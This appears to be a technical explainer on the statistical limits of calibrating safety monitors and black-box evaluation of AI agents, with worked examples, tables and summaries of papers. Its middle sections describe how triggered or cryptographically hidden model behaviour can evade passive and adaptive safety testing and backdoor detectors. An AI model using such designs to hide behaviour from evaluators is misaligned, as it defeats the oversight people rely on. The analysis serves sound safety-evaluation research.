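The estimate has a guarantee that holds for any distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build on a result by McAllester and Ortiz, which an appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives in this form: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

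1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 5,000 transcripts and γ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the error is 7.2 percentage points. Mode B makes up 0.01% of the band, and reviewers would need about 2.6 billion transcripts to guarantee an error no larger than that. Actual errors are often much smaller than the guaranteed limit, but the limit still shows roughly how coarse the method is for behaviours as rare as mode B.

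Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can be accurate relative to the missing mass for every distribution, as it would need to be to reliably tell 0.01% from 0.02%. They construct two distributions that match except in how they divide probability among very rare kinds. Samples from the two have some chance of being identical, in which case any estimator must return the same answer for both, though the true missing masses differ by a factor of 7 to 5. The proof guarantees only a small probability of failure (about 1 in 10,000, which they did not try to improve), so it rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that estimates usually fail. Good–Turing becomes accurate in relative terms when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that there are always many more rare kinds to find.

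The estimate also depends on how the reviewer defines a kind. It is 100% if every transcript counts as its own kind, and zero if all file edits, emails and password changes count as "computer use". Even with a sensible definition, the reviewer can't tell from the estimate what the unseen kinds are or how many are harmful.

### Facts that appear once in training

The best-known use of Good–Turing in AI is an argument about why language models make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that each document states at most one such fact.

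Suppose that facts appearing only once make up 20% of these training documents. By Good–Turing, about 20% of the facts in new documents will be absent from the training data. A model that matches the language it was trained on should therefore give about 80% of its probability to facts from training and 20% to new statements. But it can't distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and most kinds of fact have many more false candidates than true ones. If the facts are birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

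A model could avoid these errors by only repeating facts from training. It would then give those facts a total probability of 100% when their share of new documents is 80%, and Kalai and Vempala count the gap of 20 percentage points as miscalibration. Their simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n.

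Here n is the number of training documents. The bound also holds only if the unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. If people eat the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn the pattern and make fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, they expect a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts several corrections from that figure, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion, so the bound is informative only for very large training sets. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibrated models to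 do much worse than it.

Neither result means that errors are inevitable. A model that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, and training after the base stage can reduce errors while making the model less well calibrated. Facts that appear many times in training don't have to cause errors either.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning in this argument. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces statement y, and let p(y) be the probability that y appears in the language it was trained on. Kalai and Vempala call the model calibrated if, among the statements with g(y) = z, the average of p(y) is also z. Post-hoc calibration instead compares a confidence score with how often the scored statement is true. A model that invents birthdays could attach a confidence of 1/365 to each invented date, and those scores would be calibrated in the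 post-hoc sense. Fitting a calibration map to the scores wouldn't cause or prevent hallucinations, because it doesn't change what the model writes.

### Two worlds with the same fitting data

Fitting data that contain no transcripts from mode B leave open how often that mode is harmful. Suppose two worlds are identical except that mode B transcripts are harmful 90% of the time in the first and 0.1% of the time in the second, the same rate as ordinary work. The fitting data have the same probability in both worlds, so any method applied to them gives the same result in both, whether it is a calibration map, a confidence interval, a large neural network or a careful human reader.

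Suppose that a method estimates mode B's harm rate as q. Its errors in the two worlds add up to at least the distance between them:

|q − 0.9| + |q − 0.001| ≥ 0.899.

So the error is at least 0.4495 in at least one of the two worlds. To minimise the worst-case error, a method should answer 45%, halfway between the two possibilities, which is wrong by about 45 percentage points in either world. A Bayesian could reasonably consider the first world unlikely, but not on the basis of these data, which are equally probable in both worlds and so leave the prior odds unchanged.

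The argument holds whenever mode B is absent from the sample, whatever its share of the population. In the running example, mode B is absent from 61% of random samples of 5,000 transcripts.

### Bounds for random and adaptive testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the argument to bound the error of a safety evaluation. The evaluator wants to estimate a model's average loss in use but sees only its outputs on test inputs. Certain inputs, called triggers, switch the model to a different behaviour, and on all other inputs its outputs match those of a safe model exactly. In the running example, mode B inputs are the triggers, and the loss is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that mode B has become much more common in use than in testing and now makes up 2% of transcripts.

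| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of test inputs | 5,000 |
| ε | Probability that a test input is a trigger (at most) | 0.0001 |
| δ | Probability that an input in use is a trigger (at least) | 0.02 |
| ℓ₀ | Average loss on ordinary inputs | 0.001 |
| ℓ₁ | Average loss on triggers | 0.9 |
| L | Difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | 0.899 |

The first theorem covers a passive evaluator, who draws test inputs at random. Someone who fits a calibration map to a random sample is in the same position. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse of the two cases, a safe model or an unsafe one, is at least

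(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof has three steps.

1. The average losses of the two models in use differ by at least δL, which is about 0.018 in the example.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m the test contains no triggers, and the two models then produce the same results.
3. When the results are the same, an evaluator who has to guess which model they are testing is wrong half the time. A wrong guess puts the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint, an error of at least δL / 2. Half of that is δL / 4.

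With the values in the table, the bound is 0.0045 × 0.61 ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points. The true loss is 0.1% for the safe model and 1.9% for the unsafe one. Adding the errors in the two cases, as in the two-worlds argument, replaces the 4 with a 2 and tightens the bound to about 0.0055.

More testing lowers the bound, to about 0.0002 at 30,000 inputs. This overstates the power of testing, because the proof considers only two candidate models whose losses in use are known, so one trigger identifies the unsafe model and its loss. In practice, an evaluator who found a mode B transcript would still not know that mode B makes up 2% of transcripts in use.

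The second theorem covers an adaptive evaluator, who can choose any input and use earlier results to decide what to try next. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava selects the triggers with a random hash function, which scatters them over the input space without any pattern. Every new input then has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far, and the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. The stated bound is

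(εL / 4)(1 − mε),

which is about 0.00001 in the example, some 240 times smaller than the passive bound. The first factor has ε where the passive bound has δ, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in use as they are in testing. The second theorem therefore doesn't apply to a behaviour that is rare in testing and makes up 2% of use. There is also a gap in the proof. It assumes that a failed search leaves the expected loss in use unchanged, which requires the inputs tried to be a negligible share of the inputs met in use. If the model met only one input in use, the evaluator could test that input and know the answer.

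Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a behaviour from adaptive testing even though it appears constantly in use. The model checks each input for a kind of password, and whoever controls the inputs in use has a secret key that generates valid passwords. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding one with any feasible amount of computing. The result rests on standard but unproven assumptions about cryptography, and it fails if the evaluator can run the model's password check in the forward direction to construct valid inputs. The construction is a reasonable way to represent deliberate sabotage, but it is much less natural for a fault that arises by accident in training.

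### Assumptions that make unseen behaviour predictable

Srivastava's paper is a preprint about worst cases, and it states explicitly that its bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. It also contains errors. One is in an extension to triggers that only partly change the output, where a number c measures the change. The adaptive bound there has a factor of (1 − c), which is zero at c = 1, where the extension should reproduce the original theorem. The passive bound is more reliable because it follows from the simple argument above.

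The bounds hold because a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs carries no information about its behaviour on triggers. Real models may well be more predictable. Suppose an evaluator can measure how different two inputs are, and knows that the harm rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per unit of difference. If ordinary work has a harm rate of 0.1% and mode B lies two units away, mode B's harm rate is at most 2.1%, so the labels on ordinary work do bound the risk from mode B. But this smoothness assumption would be false in the running example, and the evaluator couldn't discover that from fitting data without mode B.

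Methods for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, rely on other kinds of structure. Some assume that triggers cluster in the model's internal representations. Others assume that planting the backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, or that small changes to an input switch the behaviour off. Srivastava builds triggers that violate each of these assumptions, but an actual backdoor may satisfy them. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly without snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Snow is easy to name and recognise, so the developer can test the car in it. The passive bound doesn't apply to tests chosen this way, and importance sampling can correct for the choice when the developer estimates overall risk.

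Access to the model's internals can also help. Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that it flags and α₀ the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone. If the probe flags a share r of inputs in use, the true share of triggers is

(r − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1).

With α₀ = α₁ = 0.95 and 6.8% of inputs flagged, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 2%. The evaluator can get this number from unlabelled inputs, without waiting for harm to occur. But the evaluator must know α₀ and α₁, and measuring α₁ requires some triggers, which the evaluator doesn't have for a mode that has never been observed.

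According to the paper, the probe also makes it possible to estimate the average loss in use, given enough samples from both testing and use. For an error of at most 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million samples from each. This part of the result is incorrect, because in the proof every test sample counts as informative about the loss on triggers, when only the flagged ones are, and because the correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong. In the example, only about 1 in 500 flagged test inputs would be a real trigger, and the rest would be false alarms on ordinary inputs. The paper's formula would then give a harm rate on triggers of about 0.3%, when the true rate is 90%.

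## How does good average calibration hide errors in subpopulations?

A score can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every group of cases it covers, even when each group has plenty of labels. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example using a calibrated estimate of the probability that each answer from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, was correct. On 87 computer-security questions where this estimate was between 70% and 80%, it averaged 76.1%, and the model was right 74.7% of the time. But the model was right on only half of the 34 questions where its written reasoning compared several plausible answers, and on 90.6% of the other 53. The estimate averaged about 76% in both groups.

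The errors nearly cancel because 34 answers are 26 points overconfident and 53 are 14 points underconfident (34 × 26 = 884 and 53 × 14 = 742). Chance alone doesn't easily explain the gaps. With 17 of 34 answers right, the 95% interval for accuracy is 34% to 66%, well below the reported confidence.

In general, suppose that a group makes up a share w of a score band, and that its true frequency differs from the reported probability by e₁. If the band as a whole is calibrated, the error e₂ on the remaining cases must satisfy

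w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂ = 0, so e₂ = −w × e₁ / (1 − w).

The smaller a group is, the smaller the opposite error needed in the rest of the band to cancel out the group's error. A 30-point error in half the band requires an opposite 30-point error in the other half, but if the group is only 1% of the band, an error of about 0.3 points on everything else is enough. In the monitor example, the calibration map underestimates the harm rate of mode B by 89.9 percentage points and overestimates that of ordinary work by only 0.009.

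Good average calibration can also hide errors in a small group when no errors cancel out. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA3, are well calibrated only in English. Suppose 95% of the test questions are in English and perfectly calibrated, while the model is 20 points overconfident on the other 5%. If every score band has this same mix, the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

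### When one correction helps every group

A calibration map fitted to pooled data removes the average error in each score band, but each group is left with the difference between its own error and that average. Suppose a band has two equally large groups, and the raw score is 20 points too high in one and 10 points too high in the other. The map lowers the score by 15 points, which reduces the error to 5 points in each group. If the raw errors were 20 points and zero, the map would lower the score by 10 points, and the group whose scores were accurate would end up with scores 10 points too low.

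*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which all the groups gained. The researchers generated images of 64 concepts, most of them related to identity, copyright or unsafe content, with three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Each image's score was its similarity to the concept according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and its label recorded whether a person saw the concept in the image. They fitted one isotonic map for images made from text prompts and another for images made from learned embeddings, vectors that stand for a concept in place of words. The two maps together used 2,688 labelled images. The table shows the results on six held-out slices of 192 images each.

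| Generator, input and wording | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, prompt, standard | 0.114 → 0.051 | 0.176 → 0.149 |
| SD 1.5, embedding, standard | 0.143 → 0.064 | 0.191 → 0.161 |
| SD 2.1, prompt, shifted | 0.129 → 0.061 | 0.183 → 0.156 |
| SD 2.1, embedding, obfuscated | 0.176 → 0.081 | 0.214 → 0.181 |
| SDXL, prompt, standard | 0.091 → 0.039 | 0.151 → 0.132 |
| SDXL, embedding, obfuscated | 0.161 → 0.074 | 0.205 → 0.173 |

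Both measures improved in all six slices, and Platt scaling also improved all six, though by less. The remaining ECE may be mostly noise, since a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 192 images. The improvement in every slice is evidence against the idea that a pooled map must make calibration worse for some groups to improve it for others. It probably happened because CLIP similarity is a poor probability estimate in much the same way for all these images, so the shared error was larger than the differences between slices.

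The result covers large groups that the fitting data already contained. Xu and colleagues included standard, shifted and obfuscated wording in the fitting data, and they explicitly don't claim that a map fitted only to standard wording would transfer. Each slice also pools 64 concepts, with an average of three images per concept. Errors on individual concepts could therefore cancel within a slice, and three images are too few to check whether they do.

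### Unusual inputs

One way to look for hidden errors is to sort inputs by how unusual they are. In 2023, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Confidence*, defined the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(X = x | Y = y).

An input is atypical if it would be improbable as a member of any class. The researchers estimated atypicality for an image classifier by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class in the network's penultimate layer. For a language model, they used the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the prompt.

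Researchers tested one classifier on a mixture of ordinary photographs and images of paintings, toys and origami from ImageNet-R. Among images with a confidence between 66% and 94%, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 percentage points in the most typical fifth of inputs and by 35 in the most atypical fifth. When the researchers fitted a separate temperature to each level of atypicality, more atypical inputs needed higher temperatures. They then built a calibration method that takes atypicality as an extra feature. In a case study on skin lesions, the method improved performance across skin tones without information about which group each patient belonged to.

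Atypicality is useful when the model's errors increase as inputs become more unusual. A harmful transcript that ends in a tidy report may look ordinary to the monitor and so get a low atypicality score. The groups in these tests were also large, each a fifth of the data.

### Searching for groups with their own errors

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search directly for kinds of input on which a model is overconfident or underconfident. They define the *miscalibration field* as the average difference between label and score at each input:

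δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x].

A negative difference means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. Each input normally has only one label, so estimating the difference requires averaging over similar inputs. It is hard to decide which inputs count as similar. Two medical questions may be close in meaning even though the model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other, and averaging them would hide both errors.

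Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small neural network, φ, to place inputs with similar errors close together. Its own input is the language model's final hidden state for the prompt. The estimated field at x is a weighted average of the observed differences rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ):

δ̂(x) = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

The weight falls from near 1 for inputs close to x to near 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Training maximises the average of δ̂², which is small when φ mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, because their differences cancel, and large when φ separates them. The average would be largest if φ isolated every input, because δ̂ would then reproduce the noise in each label. To prevent this, the training objective penalises any input whose neighbours have a total weight below 20. The researchers choose σ and the strength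 of the penalty by correcting scores on separate validation data and comparing the resulting Brier scores.

In a simulation with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the ordinary reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The estimated field had a 0.95 correlation with the true field, although the method had no information about the clusters.

The main study covers 12 base language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU (general exams), MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and MedMCQA (medicine). In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, the researchers learned the field from 80% of the data, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 10%. They called a region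 overconfident if δ̂ was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above 0.05. They took the worse of the two regions and compared its calibration error with the error on all the test data, using a version of ECE that smooths over scores instead of binning them.

In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. The largest gap was about 0.13, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. Many other pairs had a gap close to zero.

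A search can also find groups in pure noise. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the training labels 20 times for each of six model-dataset pairs and repeated the whole procedure. In every pair, the gap from the real labels was larger than the average gap from shuffled labels, and in three pairs the shuffled gap was practically zero. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, however, the average shuffled gap was 0.063, nearly half the real one.

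The study also compares isotonic regression, temperature scaling and a local correction as ways to adjust the scores. The first two improved calibration over all the test data, but their effects within the discovered regions were less consistent. They often made calibration worse where it had been good, as in the arithmetic example with raw errors of 20 points and zero. The local correction uses a fraction t = tanh(α|δ̂(x)|), where δ̂(x) is the estimated field and α is chosen on the validation data. It multiplies the score by 1 − t where the field is negative, and moves the score the fraction t of the way to 1 where the field is positive. This improved calibration in both kinds of region without worsening it elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because the same estimated field defined the regions and supplied the correction.

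The hidden groups were large on average, with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reporting that the worst region held a mean of 41% of test cases across the 18 pairs. But the sizes in their appendix average only about 26% for the same pairs, and several of the confidence intervals there have zero width, so neither figure is very reliable. The smallest of the 18 regions held 0.7% of an MMLU-Pro test set, or roughly eight questions, which is too few to measure calibration.

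The training procedure is also biased against small groups. It computes neighbours within batches of 1,024 cases, so a total weight of 20 requires a neighbourhood of about 2% of the data. A batch drawn from the monitor's lowest band would contain 0.1 mode B transcripts on average, so training would not push φ to separate them from ordinary work. The study is good evidence that language models have large hidden groups with their own calibration errors, but it provides no evidence about rare groups. The study also warns that the method may miss failures on underrepresented groups.

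### Multicalibration

If the relevant groups can be described in advance, one can require a score to be calibrated within each of them. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced this requirement as a standard of fairness. A score is *multicalibrated* if it meets the requirement for every group in a chosen collection. The collection can be very large, and its groups can overlap, as when a question about drug regulation belongs to both medicine and law.

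Exact calibration in every group is too much to ask of finite data, so practical definitions allow some error. Fedorova and colleagues measure the error in a group G by

error(G) = Σᵥ P(S = v | G) × (v − P(Y = 1 | S = v, G))²,

where v runs over the values the score can take. If μ(G) is the group's share of all cases, the score is multicalibrated with tolerance α when

error(G) ≤ α / μ(G) for every group in the collection.

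The tolerance is looser for small groups because their frequencies are harder to estimate. With α = 0.001, the condition permits these errors:

| Group's share of all cases | Largest root-mean-square error allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 1% | 32 percentage points |
| 0.1% or less | no limit |

The last row follows because error(G) cannot exceed 1, so any group whose share is at most α passes, however wrong its scores are. For mode B in the monitor's lowest band, share times error is about 0.00008, roughly the band's grouping loss. A score for that band therefore passes with any larger tolerance.

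The usual algorithm starts from an existing score and patches it.

1. Round the scores to a limited number of values.
2. For every combination of a group and a score value, find the share of all labelled cases it contains and the gap between the score and the observed frequency.
3. Choose the combination with the largest share × gap², and give its cases the observed frequency as their new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group meets the tolerance.
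5. Save the patches as a list and apply them to new cases in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

Each patch lowers the Brier score by share × gap², apart from rounding. As a small example, suppose the 87 computer-security answers are all the fitting data and each has a score of 0.76. The collection has two groups: all 87 answers, and the 34 whose reasoning weighed several possibilities. The full group has a gap of only 0.013, but the smaller group has a gap of 0.26. The algorithm lowers the smaller group's scores to 0.50, which reduces the Brier score by 0.39 × 0.26² ≈ 0.026. The other 53 answers still score 0.76, although 90.6% of them are right. The full group, which looked calibrated before, now has a gap of nearly 0.15 at that score, and the next patch raises these scores to 0.906. Together, the two patches reduce the Brier score from 0.189 to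 0.150.

The value of a patch depends on the share of labelled cases it affects, so the algorithm patches rare groups last, if at all. A correct patch for mode B would have a value of about 0.00008. If the fitting data contain no mode B transcripts, the patch has no value, even if the collection includes a group that matches mode B exactly. If the data contain one such transcript, and it is harmful, the algorithm with a very strict tolerance would set the probability of harm to 100% from that single label.

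The collection of groups also limits what the algorithm can correct. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs, one of which belongs to no group. The algorithm never changes that input's score of 0.2, even though its true probability is 0.6. Likewise, if a developer defines groups only by the topic and wording of an agent's final report, there may be no group that separates tidy reports of harmful work from other tidy reports.

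### Results with language models

Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and two sets of open-ended factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They defined some groups by topic and others by properties of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. To form the reasoning groups, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. The table gives Brier scores on held-out answers.

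| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary histogram binning with all answers in one group. Using both topic and reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by a further 18% to 26%. Compared with topic groups alone, adding the reasoning groups lowered it by 4.5% to 15.0%. The method also lowered the Brier score for detecting unsafe responses.

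Grouping answers by their reasoning improved calibration within topics even when the algorithm had no information about topics. In the six MMLU topics examined, among answers with a raw confidence above 90%, ordinary binning overestimated the accuracy of answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and underestimated the accuracy of the rest, so the same correction could help in all six. The properties used here are common and have many labelled examples. Fedorova and colleagues say the labelled data must represent the intended use, and each of their predictors did best on the benchmark used to fit it.

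Adding more groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can lower the final Brier score only if they provide a more valuable patch at some step, or if the predicted score is still miscalibrated on them at the end. Even then, the final Brier score may be worse because the algorithm takes the best patch at each step.

*MCGrad* (2025) presents a multicalibration method based on gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another. Its developers report that, in commercial use on their company's platform, it lowered log loss on 88.7% of more than 120 models and ECE on 86.0%. These are the developers' own figures, and both metrics are averaged over each model's cases, so they give little information about its small groups.

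In other settings multicalibration adds little. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran 40,000 experiments with 10 models on 8 datasets of tables, images and text, and found that models calibrated overall tend to be relatively well calibrated within groups too. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), the experiments also showed that on some tasks ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than holding back part of the data for a separate multicalibration step. Labels held back for that step can't be used to train the model, and this loss can outweigh the benefit. The largest language models Hansen and colleagues tested had 90 million parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

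*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) offers a theoretical reason why good training may be enough. A slightly larger neural network could carry out a patch internally, so if a network's loss is already close to the lowest achievable at that larger size, no patch can lower it substantially. The paper assumes unlimited data and computation, which its authors call highly unrealistic. The argument is also weak for rare groups, because a network within 0.001 of the minimum could still be missing a patch that would lower its loss by 0.00008.

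### Guarantees for individuals and for groups

Ideally, a user would have a guarantee that the probability assigned to each input, such as a transcript, is close to the truth for that input. No method can give a useful guarantee of this without assumptions about how inputs are related.

Suppose there are two worlds in which no input ever appears twice. In one, every input has a 50% chance of being labelled 1. In the other, a coin flip fixed each input's label in advance as 0 or 1. Because no input repeats, the fitting data look like a series of coin flips in both worlds.

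Now suppose that a method returns an interval for the true probability at a new input, and guarantees that the interval is right at least 95% of the time in every world. In a fixed-label world the true probability is either 0 or 1, and the fitting data give no hint which. Averaged over the possible coin flips, the interval therefore has to satisfy

½ × P(interval misses 0) + ½ × P(interval misses 1) ≤ 0.05.

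The chance that an interval misses 0, 1 or both is then at most 10%, so at least 90% of the intervals must run from 0 to 1. The same holds in the world where the true probability is always 50%, because the method receives the same kind of data there. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a related impossibility result for prediction intervals, which give a range for the outcome itself.

Guarantees for large groups escape this argument because the two kinds of world nearly agree about them. In a group of 1,000 inputs with fixed labels, the share of positives will usually be within 3 percentage points of 50%. The labels can reveal that average even though they reveal nothing about an unseen member of the group. For a group chosen in advance, with n independent labelled cases, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) says that with 95% probability the observed frequency is within

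√(ln(40) / (2n))

of the true one. This is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 43 points for 10. To cover N groups at once, one replaces 40 with 40N. For 1,000 groups with 1,000 cases each, the margin grows only from 4.3 to 7.3 points, which is why multicalibration can handle large collections. Calibration within a group needs such an estimate at every score value, so it takes more labels than these figures suggest.

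The collection can't include every possible group, though. If each input has a fixed label, the inputs with positive labels form a group whose true frequency is 100%, but nobody could identify its unseen members from the fitting data. Very small groups are also a problem, even when they are easy to describe. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that a guarantee based on too small a dataset can be too weak to be meaningful. The bound requires about 184 labelled cases from a group to estimate its frequency to within 10 percentage points. If the group makes up 1 in 10,000 transcripts, a random sample would need about 1.8 million labelled transcripts to contain that many cases on average.

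## What happens to a fitted map when the mix of behaviours changes?

A group too small to affect a calibration map at fitting time may become common later. Suppose again that mode B rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2% of the transcripts in the monitor's lowest band, perhaps because the agent gets a new tool that invites harmful shortcuts. Within each mode, harm is exactly as frequent as before. The band's harm rate is now

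0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 1.9%.

The map still returns 0.109%, which is about 17 times too low. In a million transcripts from the band, it predicts about 1,100 harmful ones, and there are about 19,000. Its error on each mode B transcript hasn't changed, but there are now 200 times as many of them.

### Inputs, base rates and relations

The right correction for distribution shift depends on which part of the data has changed. As before, X is the input (here a transcript) and Y is the label.

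| Name | What changes | What stays fixed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs, P(X) | P(Y = 1 \| X) | Reweight the labelled cases |
| Label shift | The base rate of the outcome, P(Y = 1) | P(X \| Y) | Rescale the odds, or reweight by label |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and outcome, P(Y = 1 \| X) | Possibly nothing useful | Collect new labels |

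If an agent gets more coding work and less email, that is covariate shift. If every existing kind of harmful transcript becomes five times as common, that is label shift. If the company tightens its definition of harm, the same transcript can get a different label, which is concept shift.

Label shift has a simple correction. Let π be the base rate in the fitting data and π′ the base rate in use. Then

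new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, the factor is 5.2. A calibrated probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, and multiplying these by 5.2 gives odds of 1.3, or a probability of 57%. The developer needs an estimate of the new base rate, π′, but no new labels for individual transcripts.

The rise of mode B is a covariate shift. A transcript of either mode is as likely to be harmful as before, so P(Y = 1 | X) is unchanged. But the calibration map receives only the score, and the new mix of modes has changed P(Y = 1 | S). This is not label shift, because the makeup of harmful transcripts has also changed. Mode B made up 8% of the band's harmful transcripts at fitting time and makes up 95% of them in use.

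### What reweighting needs

To correct for covariate shift, a developer gives each labelled case the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_fit(x),

where P_fit(x) is how common such an input was in the fitting data and P_use(x) is how common it is now. The developer then refits the map with these weights. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, cite methods that reweight in this way for drifting data and for label shift. The weights don't require new labels. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

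In the example, a mode B transcript has a weight of 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, and a mode A transcript has a weight of 0.98. Suppose the developer knows these weights exactly and has the usual 5,000 labelled transcripts from the band. There is a 61% chance that none of them is from mode B, in which case the reweighted harm rate is still about 0.1%. If exactly one is from mode B and it is harmful, the estimate rises to about 4%. Averaged over all possible samples, reweighting gives the right answer of 1.9%, but a single sample of this size is unlikely to give an estimate close to that.

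Reweighting changes how much each existing label counts, so it works only if every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in the fitting data, a condition statisticians call overlap. For an unobserved mode, P_fit(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined, and there is no labelled transcript to apply it to. The developer can restore overlap for inputs that have become common by collecting fresh fitting data, for example by replaying real conversations from recent use and labelling the results.

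### Tests on new words, altered text and longer lists

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) established the practice of testing a model's calibration on data that differ from its training data, and found that calibration gets worse. Three experiments from 2026 test already fitted corrections in the same way.

The cleanest comparison comes from the activation oracles described earlier, which are meant to name a secret word from another model's activations. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 samples per oracle, 300 for each of 20 secret words, and split them in two ways to fit and test calibration maps. In the random split, they fitted the map on half of all the samples and tested it on the other half, so practically every word appeared in both halves. In the split by word, they fitted the map on ten words and tested it on the other ten. The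 table shows the ECE of the answer's probability before and after Platt scaling.

| Oracle | Random split | Split by word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.046 → 0.026 | 0.072 → 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 → 0.021 | 0.184 → 0.040 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.142 → 0.030 |

On Qwen3-8B, the remaining error was seven times larger on new words than on familiar ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the map made calibration worse on new words. The two 27-billion-parameter oracles had little or no such problem.

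This is probably because some words are much harder than others. Qwen3-8B's most frequent answer across 20 samples was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% of the time for "rock". A map fitted on ten words reflects how often answers about those words are right at each confidence level, and another ten words can have a different average accuracy.

The confidence that the oracles write down as a number is uninformative, so a calibration map can do little more than replace it with the accuracy on the fitting words. The error that remains on new words is then roughly the difference in accuracy between the two sets. After Platt scaling, this error was 0.219 for Qwen3-8B, 0.139 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.110 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.035 for Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B probably did well because the draw gave it two sets of about equal difficulty. On Gemma-3-27B, accuracy differed by about 11 points between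 the sets, but the answer's probability reflected most of that difference, so the map fitted to that probability transferred fairly well.

Torrielli and colleagues drew the ten words only once, so another draw could change the figures for any oracle. The new words also belonged to the same task as the old ones. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no examples of it, and the researchers call this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. For this case, they suggest using the uncalibrated confidence to decide which answers to check by hand first.

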